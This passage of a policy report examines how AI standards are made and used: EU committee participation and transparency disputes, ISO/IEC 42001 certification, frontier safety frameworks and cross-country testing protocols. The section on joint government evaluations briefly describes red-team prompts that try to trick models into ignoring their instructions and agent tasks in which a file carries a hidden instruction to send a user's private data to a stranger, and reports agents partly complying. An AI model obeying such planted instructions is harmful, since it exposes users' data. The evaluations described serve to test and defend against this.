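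Process standards go out of date more slowly because they don't describe particular models. But a requirement to assess risks before each release, for example, leaves the developer to decide which risks to look for and how. Schiff warns that badly designed process standards can lead to box-ticking.

None of these methods would let a formal committee keep up with AI, but it may not need to. It could agree on matters that change slowly, such as what a developer should record and who should check it, and refer to outside tests that specialists update more often. The committee would have less control over those tests, so it would need to specify who may change them and how.

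### Who takes part

Even a fast committee may reach the wrong agreement if the people affected by its rules don't take part. ISO and IEC define consensus in terms of "concerned interests", but someone has to represent those interests at meetings, often for years. The costs include staff time, travel and, in some countries, membership fees. A large technology company can treat these as a business expense, while a charity or university department usually has to find a grant.

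The EU pays some organisations to take part in developing standards. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 to ECOS, an environmental coalition, and €366,000 to ETUC, a trade union confederation. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, received €1.65 million. The total of about €4.2 million covers their work on all European standards, not just those for AI. A Commission evaluation in 2025 found that EU money covered most of these groups' costs, but they still complained of long procedures, expense and a shortage of people with the right skills.

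Funding has given these organisations some influence. A representative of Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. They included representatives of Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online.

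The balance between industry and other participants is harder to establish. JTC 21's task group sent its participants a questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission concluded from the results that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is evidence against the claim that big technology companies dominate, but it does not disprove it, because a count of people does not show how many hours each spent or whose proposals ended up in the text. The "independent" category might also include consultants with corporate clients, and the Commission has no official figures on experts' employers to check the survey against.

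The Commission argues that companies have technical knowledge the work requires and will be the main users of the standards. At the Copenhagen meeting, its representatives blamed JTC 21's long delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Excluding corporate experts would make that shortage worse. But the companies that know the most about advanced AI also have the most to gain from lenient rules.

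Many of SC 42's members are developing countries, and all participating members' votes count equally. But specialists in working groups write the drafts, so a country with few AI specialists may vote on a text it had little part in writing. Such countries also find it harder to start a project, because five members have to name experts for it. ISO encourages "twinning", in which one national body helps another build its capacity, but this depends on finding a willing partner.

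### The complaint about the EU's AI committee

Most of what outsiders know about participation in JTC 21 emerged through a dispute over harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support EU laws. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration by EU institutions. The complaint was against the Commission because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, which the Ombudsman cannot investigate.

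The group's legal argument began with a 2016 ruling of the EU Court of Justice, *James Elliott Construction*, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The group reasoned that the public should therefore be able to see who writes the standards and how. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and to make consultants disclose their clients. It also asked for public access to minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests on the committee.

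CEN and CENELEC's rules make it hard to find out who takes part in their committees and whom they work for. Working documents should stay within the participating organisations. When participants use information that is not in the official minutes, a code of conduct tells them not to reveal who else was present, or whom those people work for, without consent. Even Commission officials with access to the committee's online platform can see only which national body appointed each expert.

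The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had already described transparency as a key principle for standards organisations. In its longer reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely and check the finished standards, but said that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for drafting them. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers on JTC 21. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail.

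The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same requirement here would exclude anyone working for a company that sells AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but not a reason against the request to publish affiliations, since a Microsoft employee could disclose the connection and continue to take part. About publication, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

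CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more to inform the public about AI than was usual for other standards. They pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter that ETUC coordinates, which had about 500 subscribers. They also noted that every draft goes through a public enquiry. ETUC explains that anyone in a member country can comment at that stage without joining a national standards body. But the text is nearly complete by then, and a reader can't see which alternatives the experts rejected or who argued against them.

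In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision dated 25 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve more of civil society. She also found that it reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

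The decision clears the Commission of wrongdoing but does not show that the committee is balanced. The group's concern about corporate influence remains hard to test while affiliations stay confidential. This confidentiality also matters for using standards to build trust between rivals, because a laboratory or government deciding whether to rely on a safety rule would want to know whether its competitors wrote it.

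### Who decides what is fair or safe enough

Some critics argue that questions such as what counts as fair treatment or how much risk is acceptable are political, and that technical experts have no mandate to answer them, even on a committee with balanced membership. In *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the European Ombudsman observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights, as well as technical choices.

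An invented example shows why expertise can't settle the matter. A bank uses an AI system to decide on loans for two groups of 100 people. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 30 would. A system that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60 people in A and 30 in B, so people in A would be twice as likely to get a loan. To approve the same number in each group without changing the total, the bank would have to lend to 45 people in each, refusing 15 in A who would have repaid and lending to 15 in B who would not repay.

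A statistician can calculate approval rates and errors, but choosing which to make equal across groups depends on what a society owes each group. A committee that includes only one of these measures in a standard has already made part of that choice. Hennessy and Mügge argue in *European standardization in flux* that using standards to support laws assumes politics can be neatly separated from technical detail, and that this is no longer possible when experts have to turn ideas such as discrimination or safety into requirements.

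Defining "risk" can involve a value judgement, because the definition partly determines whom a standard protects. A company can reduce the risks to its own business without reducing the risks to the people its systems affect. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act, partly because the standard and the law mean fundamentally different things by risk.

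Schiff cites an analysis of major American laws from 1947 to 2016 that found over 99% delegated meaningful responsibility to government agencies. Private standards bodies do not answer to an elected government in the way these agencies do. Schiff describes the technical bodies that now receive this responsibility as relatively opaque and sometimes captured by the interests they are supposed to regulate.

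Defenders of standards can reply that a committee only has to specify how to measure something, and that legislators can decide what result is good enough. A standard might explain how to estimate the chance that a model would help someone make a weapon, without setting the highest acceptable chance. Existing documents often work this way. Schiff notes that ISO/IEC reports on bias and on the robustness of neural networks introduce expectations about performance but often don't set exact numerical thresholds.

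This division of labour works only if legislators do their part. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. If the standard gives none either, the developer chooses. JTC 21's planned standard on bias would leave some of this choice to developers and users, since its scope includes bias that they do not want "according to their specification". But the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards requires wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, so drafters face pressure to be precise about questions that the law left open.

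The Commission can give some political direction by taking part in the discussions. It told the Ombudsman that its officials explain the law but do not write the standards, and that it has no power to interfere in technical content that meets the law's requirements. Hennessy and Mügge describe a more active role, based on documents, observation and ten interviews, though most of the people they spoke to would talk freely only off the record. They report that, by the EU's own admission, the Commission has intervened in exceptional ways, especially on difficult questions of fundamental rights. This gives a public authority more say, but they warn that it could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting.

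Leaving thresholds to national legislators also makes it harder to coordinate rival developers. Countries could use the same test but accept different results, and laboratories might move to wherever the limit was loosest. A shared method would at least let governments see who was accepting more risk and negotiate over it. Diplomats would have to handle that negotiation, because a technical committee could not.

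### Paying to read the rules

National standards bodies sell many standards, and the income helps pay for the system that produces them. For a company seeking certification, the price is small compared with the cost of an audit. It matters more to a researcher or campaign group that wants to compare dozens of standards, and to anyone who thinks people should be able to read the law without paying.

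In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that the Commission had to disclose four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had requested copies, and the Commission had refused. The Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing these four.

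The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no equivalent right to see drafts, agendas or minutes. It also says it must refuse requests for preparatory documents because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman pointed out in an April 2026 letter that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also extend to these documents (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

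The ruling had little immediate effect on AI. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, the Official Journal had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. The ruling also does not cover international standards that have no such role in EU law. Free access to all AI standards would make it easier for outsiders to check developers' claims, but the standards bodies would have to replace the lost income. Higher membership fees could drive away the charities and smaller countries that already struggle to take part. Public funding would avoid this but make the standards bodies more dependent on governments.

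## Management standards: what they ask of an AI developer

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements rather than giving advice, so an outside auditor can check whether a company meets them. It covers a company's "management system", meaning the policies, goals and procedures for running its AI work. ISO (2023) gave it the same clause numbers and core terms as the standards on quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its existing system.

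The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a sole trader with a chatbot to a laboratory training frontier models. Because its scope is so broad, it contains little detail about any particular kind of AI. Companies choose their own methods of managing risk.

### From a policy to a list of controls

Larch, a hypothetical company with 300 staff, trains a language model and sells a coding assistant built on it. A bank will buy the assistant only if Larch holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

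Larch begins by writing down the scope of its management system. It could include the whole company, but it limits the scope to the coding assistant and the team that maintains it, leaving out the researchers training the next model. The standard allows this and, when a system covers only part of an organisation, defines "top management" as the people who run that part.

Those managers then write an AI policy, which must commit the company to meeting the requirements that apply to it and to continually improving the management system. They must also make someone responsible for ensuring that the system follows the standard and for reporting to them on how well it works.

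Larch next carries out a risk assessment. It sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, identifies its risks, and considers how each could affect the company, individuals and societies. It estimates the likelihood of each risk where it can, then compares the results with its criteria.

Suppose Larch scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies the two and treats any result above 10 as unacceptable. It gives the risk that the assistant writes insecure code a 4 for likelihood and a 3 for severity. The result is 12, so Larch has to act. A competitor with the same product and scores but a limit of 15 could leave the risk alone. Both companies could pass an audit, because the standard requires them to have criteria but doesn't specify which ones.

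The standard also requires an impact assessment focused on people outside the company. The assessment must cover the consequences of deploying the system, of its intended use and of foreseeable misuse. Larch would have to consider criminals using its assistant to write malware, even if this did Larch no harm.

Larch then chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk, such as a filter for malicious requests or a rule that a senior engineer must approve each release. Mohandas, writing for the professional network Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 controls under nine objectives in an annex to the standard. Larch must compare its own controls with this list to make sure it has missed nothing necessary, but it can leave out listed controls or add others. As Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* says, the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Larch explains each choice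 in a document called a statement of applicability. Designated managers then approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

After that, Larch has to check its own work through internal audits and management reviews, and correct any problems it finds. Say an internal auditor discovers that 3 of 20 updates went out without a risk assessment. Larch could carry out the three assessments late, but the standard also expects "corrective action", which removes the cause. For example, Larch might change its release software to block any update without a risk assessment.

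ISO/IEC 23894 gives more help with finding and handling risks. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, and keeps its structure of principles, framework and process. *Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026), a summary in the OECD's database of AI policies, explains that the standard's annexes list common objectives and sources of risk in AI. They also give an example of how to match the steps of risk management to the stages of an AI system's life. Larch could use the list to prompt its staff and the example to decide when to repeat an assessment. But ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance that each organisation can adapt, so it does not settle whether Larch's limit should be 10 or 15.

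### The outside audit

Larch now hires a certifier. Certifiers for this standard are still fairly new. Britain's accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution in January 2026 as the first certifier under the service's own scheme, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations.

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO 2025) sets out who may carry out certification audits. Auditors must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years and have at least one year's experience with AI. The certifier can't advise Larch on managing AI or carry out its internal audits. One year of AI experience is not much preparation for judging the risks of an advanced model, though the team as a whole must know the kinds of AI it is auditing and can bring in technical experts.

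IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a guide from an accreditation body, describes the two stages of the audit. In stage 1 the auditors read Larch's documents and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they visit, interview staff, watch people work and look through records for evidence that Larch follows its own procedures.

Larch may not want to show the auditors everything. Before the audit, the certifier has to ask whether any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to share. If the certifier decides it can't audit adequately without that material, the audit can't go ahead until Larch grants access. Otherwise Larch can withhold it and still be certified. This is close to the "partial openness" that Cihon hoped for, since an outsider sees internal records in confidence and rivals see only the outcome. How much rivals can learn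 from the outcome depends on what the auditors saw.

Auditors also can't read every record, so they take samples. Suppose Larch released 40 updates last year, 4 of them without the required risk assessment, and the auditors pick 8 updates at random. They miss the problem if all 4 faulty updates are among the 32 they don't examine. The chance of this is (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 39%. ISO (2015) acknowledges in its general rules for certifiers that, because of sampling, an audit doesn't guarantee complete conformity.

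If the auditors find a faulty update, they record a "nonconformity", a failure to meet a requirement. It is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and several minor failures on the same point can add up to a major one. Larch has to work out the cause and propose a remedy, because the auditors are not supposed to suggest one. Before certification, a minor failure needs only a plan for correcting it, while a major one needs a remedy that the certifier has verified. If the certifier hasn't verified the remedy within six months of the end of stage 2, the auditors have to repeat that stage.

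Someone who did not carry out the audit makes the final decision on certification. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a calendar year until the next full audit. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had its first surveillance audit in November 2025, a year after announcing its certificate, and the auditors reported no findings, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023 with no findings*. A developer could replace its main model several times between two audits.

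### What the certificate establishes

Under ISO's general rules, certification demonstrates that a management system meets the standard's requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and works in practice. For Larch, this means independent auditors have seen evidence that staff assess risks, approve releases and correct mistakes, so customers do not have to rely only on Larch's own assurances.

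But Larch sets its own policy and objectives, so it could hold a valid certificate and still sell a dangerous product. Suppose its managers assessed the risk that the assistant could help someone make a biological weapon and judged it acceptable. The auditors would look for a record of the assessment and the approval, but the standard has no figure for acceptable risk that they could compare it with. Auditors also usually rely on interviews, observation and reading records, and do not test the model.

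The certificate must include a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products. Some certifiers go further. EY CertifyPoint audited Google under the same general rules for ISO 9001, the quality standard, and its *Certificate* (2026) disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified organisation.

Companies' announcements can blur this difference. Anthropic (2025) described its certification as independent validation of its framework for managing risk, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements. The certificate is good evidence that Anthropic has procedures for testing, but not that a particular model did well in the tests.

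### Which companies hold it

Several of the leading developers have the certificate, but its scope varies. AWS announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, a workplace assistant; and two tools that extract text from documents and speech. Google's covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and the company has announced certification for Security Copilot and for the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry.

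Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an accredited American certifier. The announcement refers to the company's AI management system without naming products, but Anthropic lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes the broadest scope, covering the company's consumer and business AI products and models, in its role as both a "producer" and a "provider" of AI. According to CEPA, IBM is also certified.

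Most of these descriptions cover products that customers can buy. OpenAI's comes closest to including development, since it mentions models and production, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that OpenAI is still training. The focus on products fits the reason companies seek certification. CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" and attributes its appeal to the evidence it gives nervous corporate customers. Those customers have more reason to ask about the products they use than about laboratory experiments.

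### What frontier AI would require beyond this

A general management standard works best when a company knows roughly what can go wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) points out that developers of frontier AI also have to prepare for abilities that no model yet has. Suppose Larch's researchers begin training a model that might guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Larch's certified procedures would require them to assess risks, but a standard meant to prevent this kind of harm would have to be much more specific.

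It would name the severe risks that every developer must examine, so that Larch could not leave biological weapons out of its assessment. It would also need capability thresholds, which are measurable signs that a model can contribute to one of these harms. Developers should set the thresholds before they see the test results, because a company that sets one afterwards can put it just above its model's score.

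Each threshold then needs corresponding safeguards, which might include training the model to refuse certain requests or checking who is using it. These do little good if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because the thief can run a copy and remove the safeguards. The standard would therefore have to specify which attackers the developer must be able to keep out. It would also need to state what happens if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Without a condition for stopping, the developer could record that the safeguards were late and carry on.

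*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) borrows practices from aviation and nuclear power, and recommends doing risk management before the final training run, partly to reduce the burden. A developer that waits until it has paid for the run will also find it harder to accept that it should not release the model.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most detailed attempt by a public authority to write down such rules. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names four risks that signatories must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or shut down a model. The European Commission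 says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

Signatories divide each risk into tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the current model has reached, so that the company plans ahead. The company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, and it may proceed with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company sets the tiers and judges the risks itself. The Code requires it to justify its choices to the EU's AI Office, which is a stronger check than ISO/IEC 42001 provides, but two signatories can still set different limits on acceptable risk.

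Companies' own frameworks have a similar structure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. Each category has a "High" threshold for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" threshold for models that could open new routes.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) |
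|---|---|---|---|
| Named severe risks | None; the company identifies its own | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Capability thresholds | None | The company sets measurable tiers for each risk | "High" and "Critical" for each risk |
| Safeguards tied to thresholds | The company chooses controls for the risks it finds | The company describes what it needs at each tier | Required before release at "High", and also during development at "Critical" |
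| Security of model weights | No specific level | Protection against insiders, outside groups other than states, and other expected attackers | Stronger security from "High" upwards |
| Conditions for stopping | Managers decide whether to accept the remaining risk | The company does not proceed while it judges a risk unacceptable | No release at "High", and no further development at "Critical", until safeguards are sufficient |
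| Who checks | An independent certifier | The EU's AI Office, which receives the framework and a report on each model | An internal advisory group, with company leaders making the decision |

OpenAI's framework would give Larch's researchers far more guidance than ISO/IEC 42001, but OpenAI can rewrite it. The April 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes sense for a single company, which would otherwise be burdened by its precautions while the danger existed anyway. But it also means that one careless developer could lead others to weaken their precautions, the problem Cihon wanted shared standards to solve.

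Definitions can differ even within one company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI has since published a Frontier Governance Framework, which it matched to the EU Code and a California law. It defines systemic risk by events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Outsiders comparing developers have to first check which definition each one uses.

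A common structure for developers' safety frameworks seems achievable, though agreeing on the content is harder. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, is written for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the EU Code, and also on elements that companies' policies already share. It is in the public domain, so any company can copy it, and it combines ready-made wording with blank sections for the developer to fill in.

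### The American project on frontier risks

The INCITS 594202x project, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", opened to participants in June 2026 and could turn some of this into a formal standard. ANSI describes a specialised framework for the most advanced general-purpose systems that covers the whole risk management process, and gives advanced cybersecurity and biological threats as examples of what it should address. The announcement does not mention thresholds, security levels for model weights or conditions for stopping, so it is too early to put the project in the table.

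The standard's value for coordination will depend on whether it defines thresholds or only requires each developer to set its own. If it defines them, companies that follow it will have to treat the same result as a warning, and none of them could change the definition alone. If it leaves them to developers, it will repeat the approach of ISO/IEC 42001, which requires risk criteria but lets each company decide their content. Committee participants may prefer this approach because it is easier to agree on and slower to go out of date.

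There is also a reasonable case for not setting a threshold yet. Signatories to the EU Code acknowledge that finding the most effective methods of making these models safe "remains an evolving challenge", and a committee that fixed a threshold too early might tie developers to a poor test. The committee could still require developers to publish and explain their own thresholds, which would make differences between companies visible. The project is also American, so a developer in China or Europe would have less reason to follow it unless SC 42 took it up.

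### Paperwork and evidence

Critics say process standards reward paperwork. Larch chose what its system would cover, wrote the policy, set the risk limit and picked the controls. The auditors then checked whether Larch had followed its own plan. A company with modest aims and well-kept records could pass more easily than one that set hard targets and sometimes missed them. Filling in the forms also leaves engineers less time to test the model.

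Companies pay the certifiers that audit them, and ISO's general rules class this payment as a potential threat to the certifier's impartiality. The company also agrees the audit dates in advance, learns the auditors' names and can object to any of them. These arrangements help ensure that the right staff are present and that no auditor has a connection with a competitor. But they also give the company time to prepare its records, and make it unlikely that auditors will see how it operates when it isn't expecting an audit.

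Paperwork can be useful evidence. If Larch's assistant helped criminals attack a hospital, an investigator could use the company's records to find out whether anyone there had foreseen it, which controls the company had decided against and why, and which manager had accepted the remaining risk. Without those records, Larch could plausibly say that nobody had thought of it. Managers may also read an approval more carefully if they know their names will be on it.

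For this to work, responsibilities have to be specific. ISO/IEC 42001 requires managers to assign and communicate the relevant roles, but specifies only two responsibilities, ensuring conformity with the standard and reporting on performance. The EU Code goes further, requiring signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is effective. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns this division of responsibilities into a detailed checklist, because that part of the commitment most needed clarifying.

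The reply is weaker for outsiders who can't see the records. A regulator may have the power to demand them, but a rival laboratory usually sees only the certificate. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company should make its policy and necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which gives it wide discretion to refuse. Some companies share more than they have to. Microsoft, for example, offers the audit report for Microsoft 365 as well as the certificate. That kind of disclosure matters more for building trust between competitors than the certificate alone.

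It is harder to tell whether any of this changes how AI developers behave. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. It covered the companies' written commitments, not whether the companies keep them.

One case does show a threshold in a company's framework leading it to take burdensome precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection for its weights and tighter safeguards against help with weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer rule it out. However, Anthropic was judging its own model, and it is unclear what it would have done without a written threshold.

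A proper test of certification would resemble Potoski and Prakash's study of ISO 14001, which covered thousands of facilities. But frontier AI has few developers, and many of the largest already hold the certificate. Researchers would also need a measure of safe conduct that did not come from the companies.

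## Testing standards: making results comparable across countries

A management certificate shows that a developer has procedures for testing its models, but a government that wants to know what a model can do needs test results. If laboratories in two countries report different results for the same model, the difference may come from the tests rather than the model.

### What two laboratories have to fix

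Suppose laboratories in Canada and Japan both want to measure how well a model finds security flaws in software. They need to set the same task, because finding a flaw is usually easier than writing a program that exploits it. They also need to use the same prompts (the instructions and questions given to the model), or at least equally hard ones. They have to agree on which tools the model can use, such as web search, and how many attempts it gets at each question.

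The laboratories also have to agree on how much computing a model may use, because many models can reason at length before answering and testers can choose how much of this to allow. They need rules for scoring partial answers and refusals, and they must decide whether people, a program or another AI model will mark the work. Each laboratory should state how uncertain its result is. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so if the other laboratory reports 75%, the difference might be due to chance.

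A test is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives similar results. It is valid if it measures what the testers say it measures. A written quiz about locks might be reliable but would not be a valid test of whether someone can pick one.

### What "at least 90%" means

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that the choice of protocol can decide whether a model passes. The researchers, who all work at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. They put every question to each of 18 models six times, without tools.

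If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, its score for a single try is 5/6, or 83%. If it gets four tries and needs only one right answer, it scores 100%, because at most one of the four can be wrong. If all four must be right, it scores 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers leave out the wrong one.

The strictest score requires four right answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 out of 16. A model with a 1% chance of error on each try would get all 16 right only 85% of the time if its errors were independent. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest score.

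| What counts as success | Models scoring at least 90%, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| At least one right answer in 16 tries across a family | 18 |
| At least one right answer in four tries at a question | 14 |
| A right answer on a single try | 12 |
| Four right answers in four tries at a question | 9 |
| Sixteen right answers in 16 tries across a family | 1 |

A rule requiring "at least 90%" could therefore admit every model or only one, depending on the protocol. That one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% with a margin of error of 4.3 points, so its true score might be below 90%. The rule would also have to specify whether the whole margin of error range must be at or above 90%.

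The computing budget also affects scores. On the strictest score, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 35.3% with low reasoning effort and 67.6% at its highest setting, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon's score barely changed. Two laboratories that chose different settings could therefore rank the same models differently.

Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions were harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% under this rule and would have scored 67.4% if refusals had counted as correct. In a test of whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a refusal might be the right response, but it would not show whether the model had the knowledge to help.

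Fixing the protocol doesn't make a test valid for every purpose. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, so the overall score would mislead a regulator who treated it as a measure of reasoning. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

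### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have tried to run the same tests together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

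*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise that tested whether models' safeguards work outside English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore's institute ran the tests in ten languages on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts were requests for help with crimes, invasions of privacy and breaches of intellectual property, or attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Both an AI model and people who knew the language judged each response.

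On average, the human judges found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues did not reveal which model was which. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to trick the model. When a prompt received different verdicts in English and another language, the model had usually given substantially different answers.

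The choice of judge also affected the results. The AI judge disagreed with people about more than 5% of the responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model opened with a warning but then provided harmful information, and the AI judge accepted the answer. A laboratory that relied on this judge alone would have overestimated how well the safeguards worked.

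Translating a prompt without changing its content can make results less comparable if the law or culture differs between countries. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese responses from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for copyright violation.

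Another exercise tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). For fraud and leaks, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger.

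The larger model passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. Two AI judges disagreed with the human graders more often than in the language exercise, one on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges tended to be more lenient. If an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the human graders failed it for partly complying, but an AI judge might pass it.

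People also disagreed, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing names. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the code of the matching tool, which could make the tool fail. Under the grading rules, an agent could fail some harmless tasks because it could not use its tools. A low pass rate therefore partly reflected incompetence, which makes the test a less valid measure of safety.

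With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so small gaps between languages mean little. The main results in both exercises also came from a single run, so Seah and colleagues gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures. Korea's institute did repeat some tests, running five rounds at each of 11 settings for "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. It found that temperature had no significant effect. Laboratories may not need to match every setting, but these repeat tests covered only one model and one set of tasks, which is too little evidence to show which settings they can safely ignore.

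The network's reports do not list the United States as a participant in either exercise. The exercises show that institutes in nine jurisdictions can run a common test, but also that agreeing on the questions is only a small part of making the results comparable.

### What the network agreed in July 2026

The network completed its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators who use existing, automatically marked tests on models. The United States had more influence on this document than on the joint exercises. NIST (2026) reported that the early consensus reflected much of its centre's work, including draft guidance on benchmarks, and the document repeatedly refers readers to that draft. The document is guidance rather than a standard because government institutes, not a recognised standards body, agreed the text.

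NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start and to explain why their chosen test measures it. They should run several trials of each question, report the uncertainty and check AI judges against human ones. They should also record the model's version, its reasoning effort, whether its safeguards were on and which company ran it, because the same model can have different abilities when different companies run it. Full logs of the model's inputs and outputs let others check the work.

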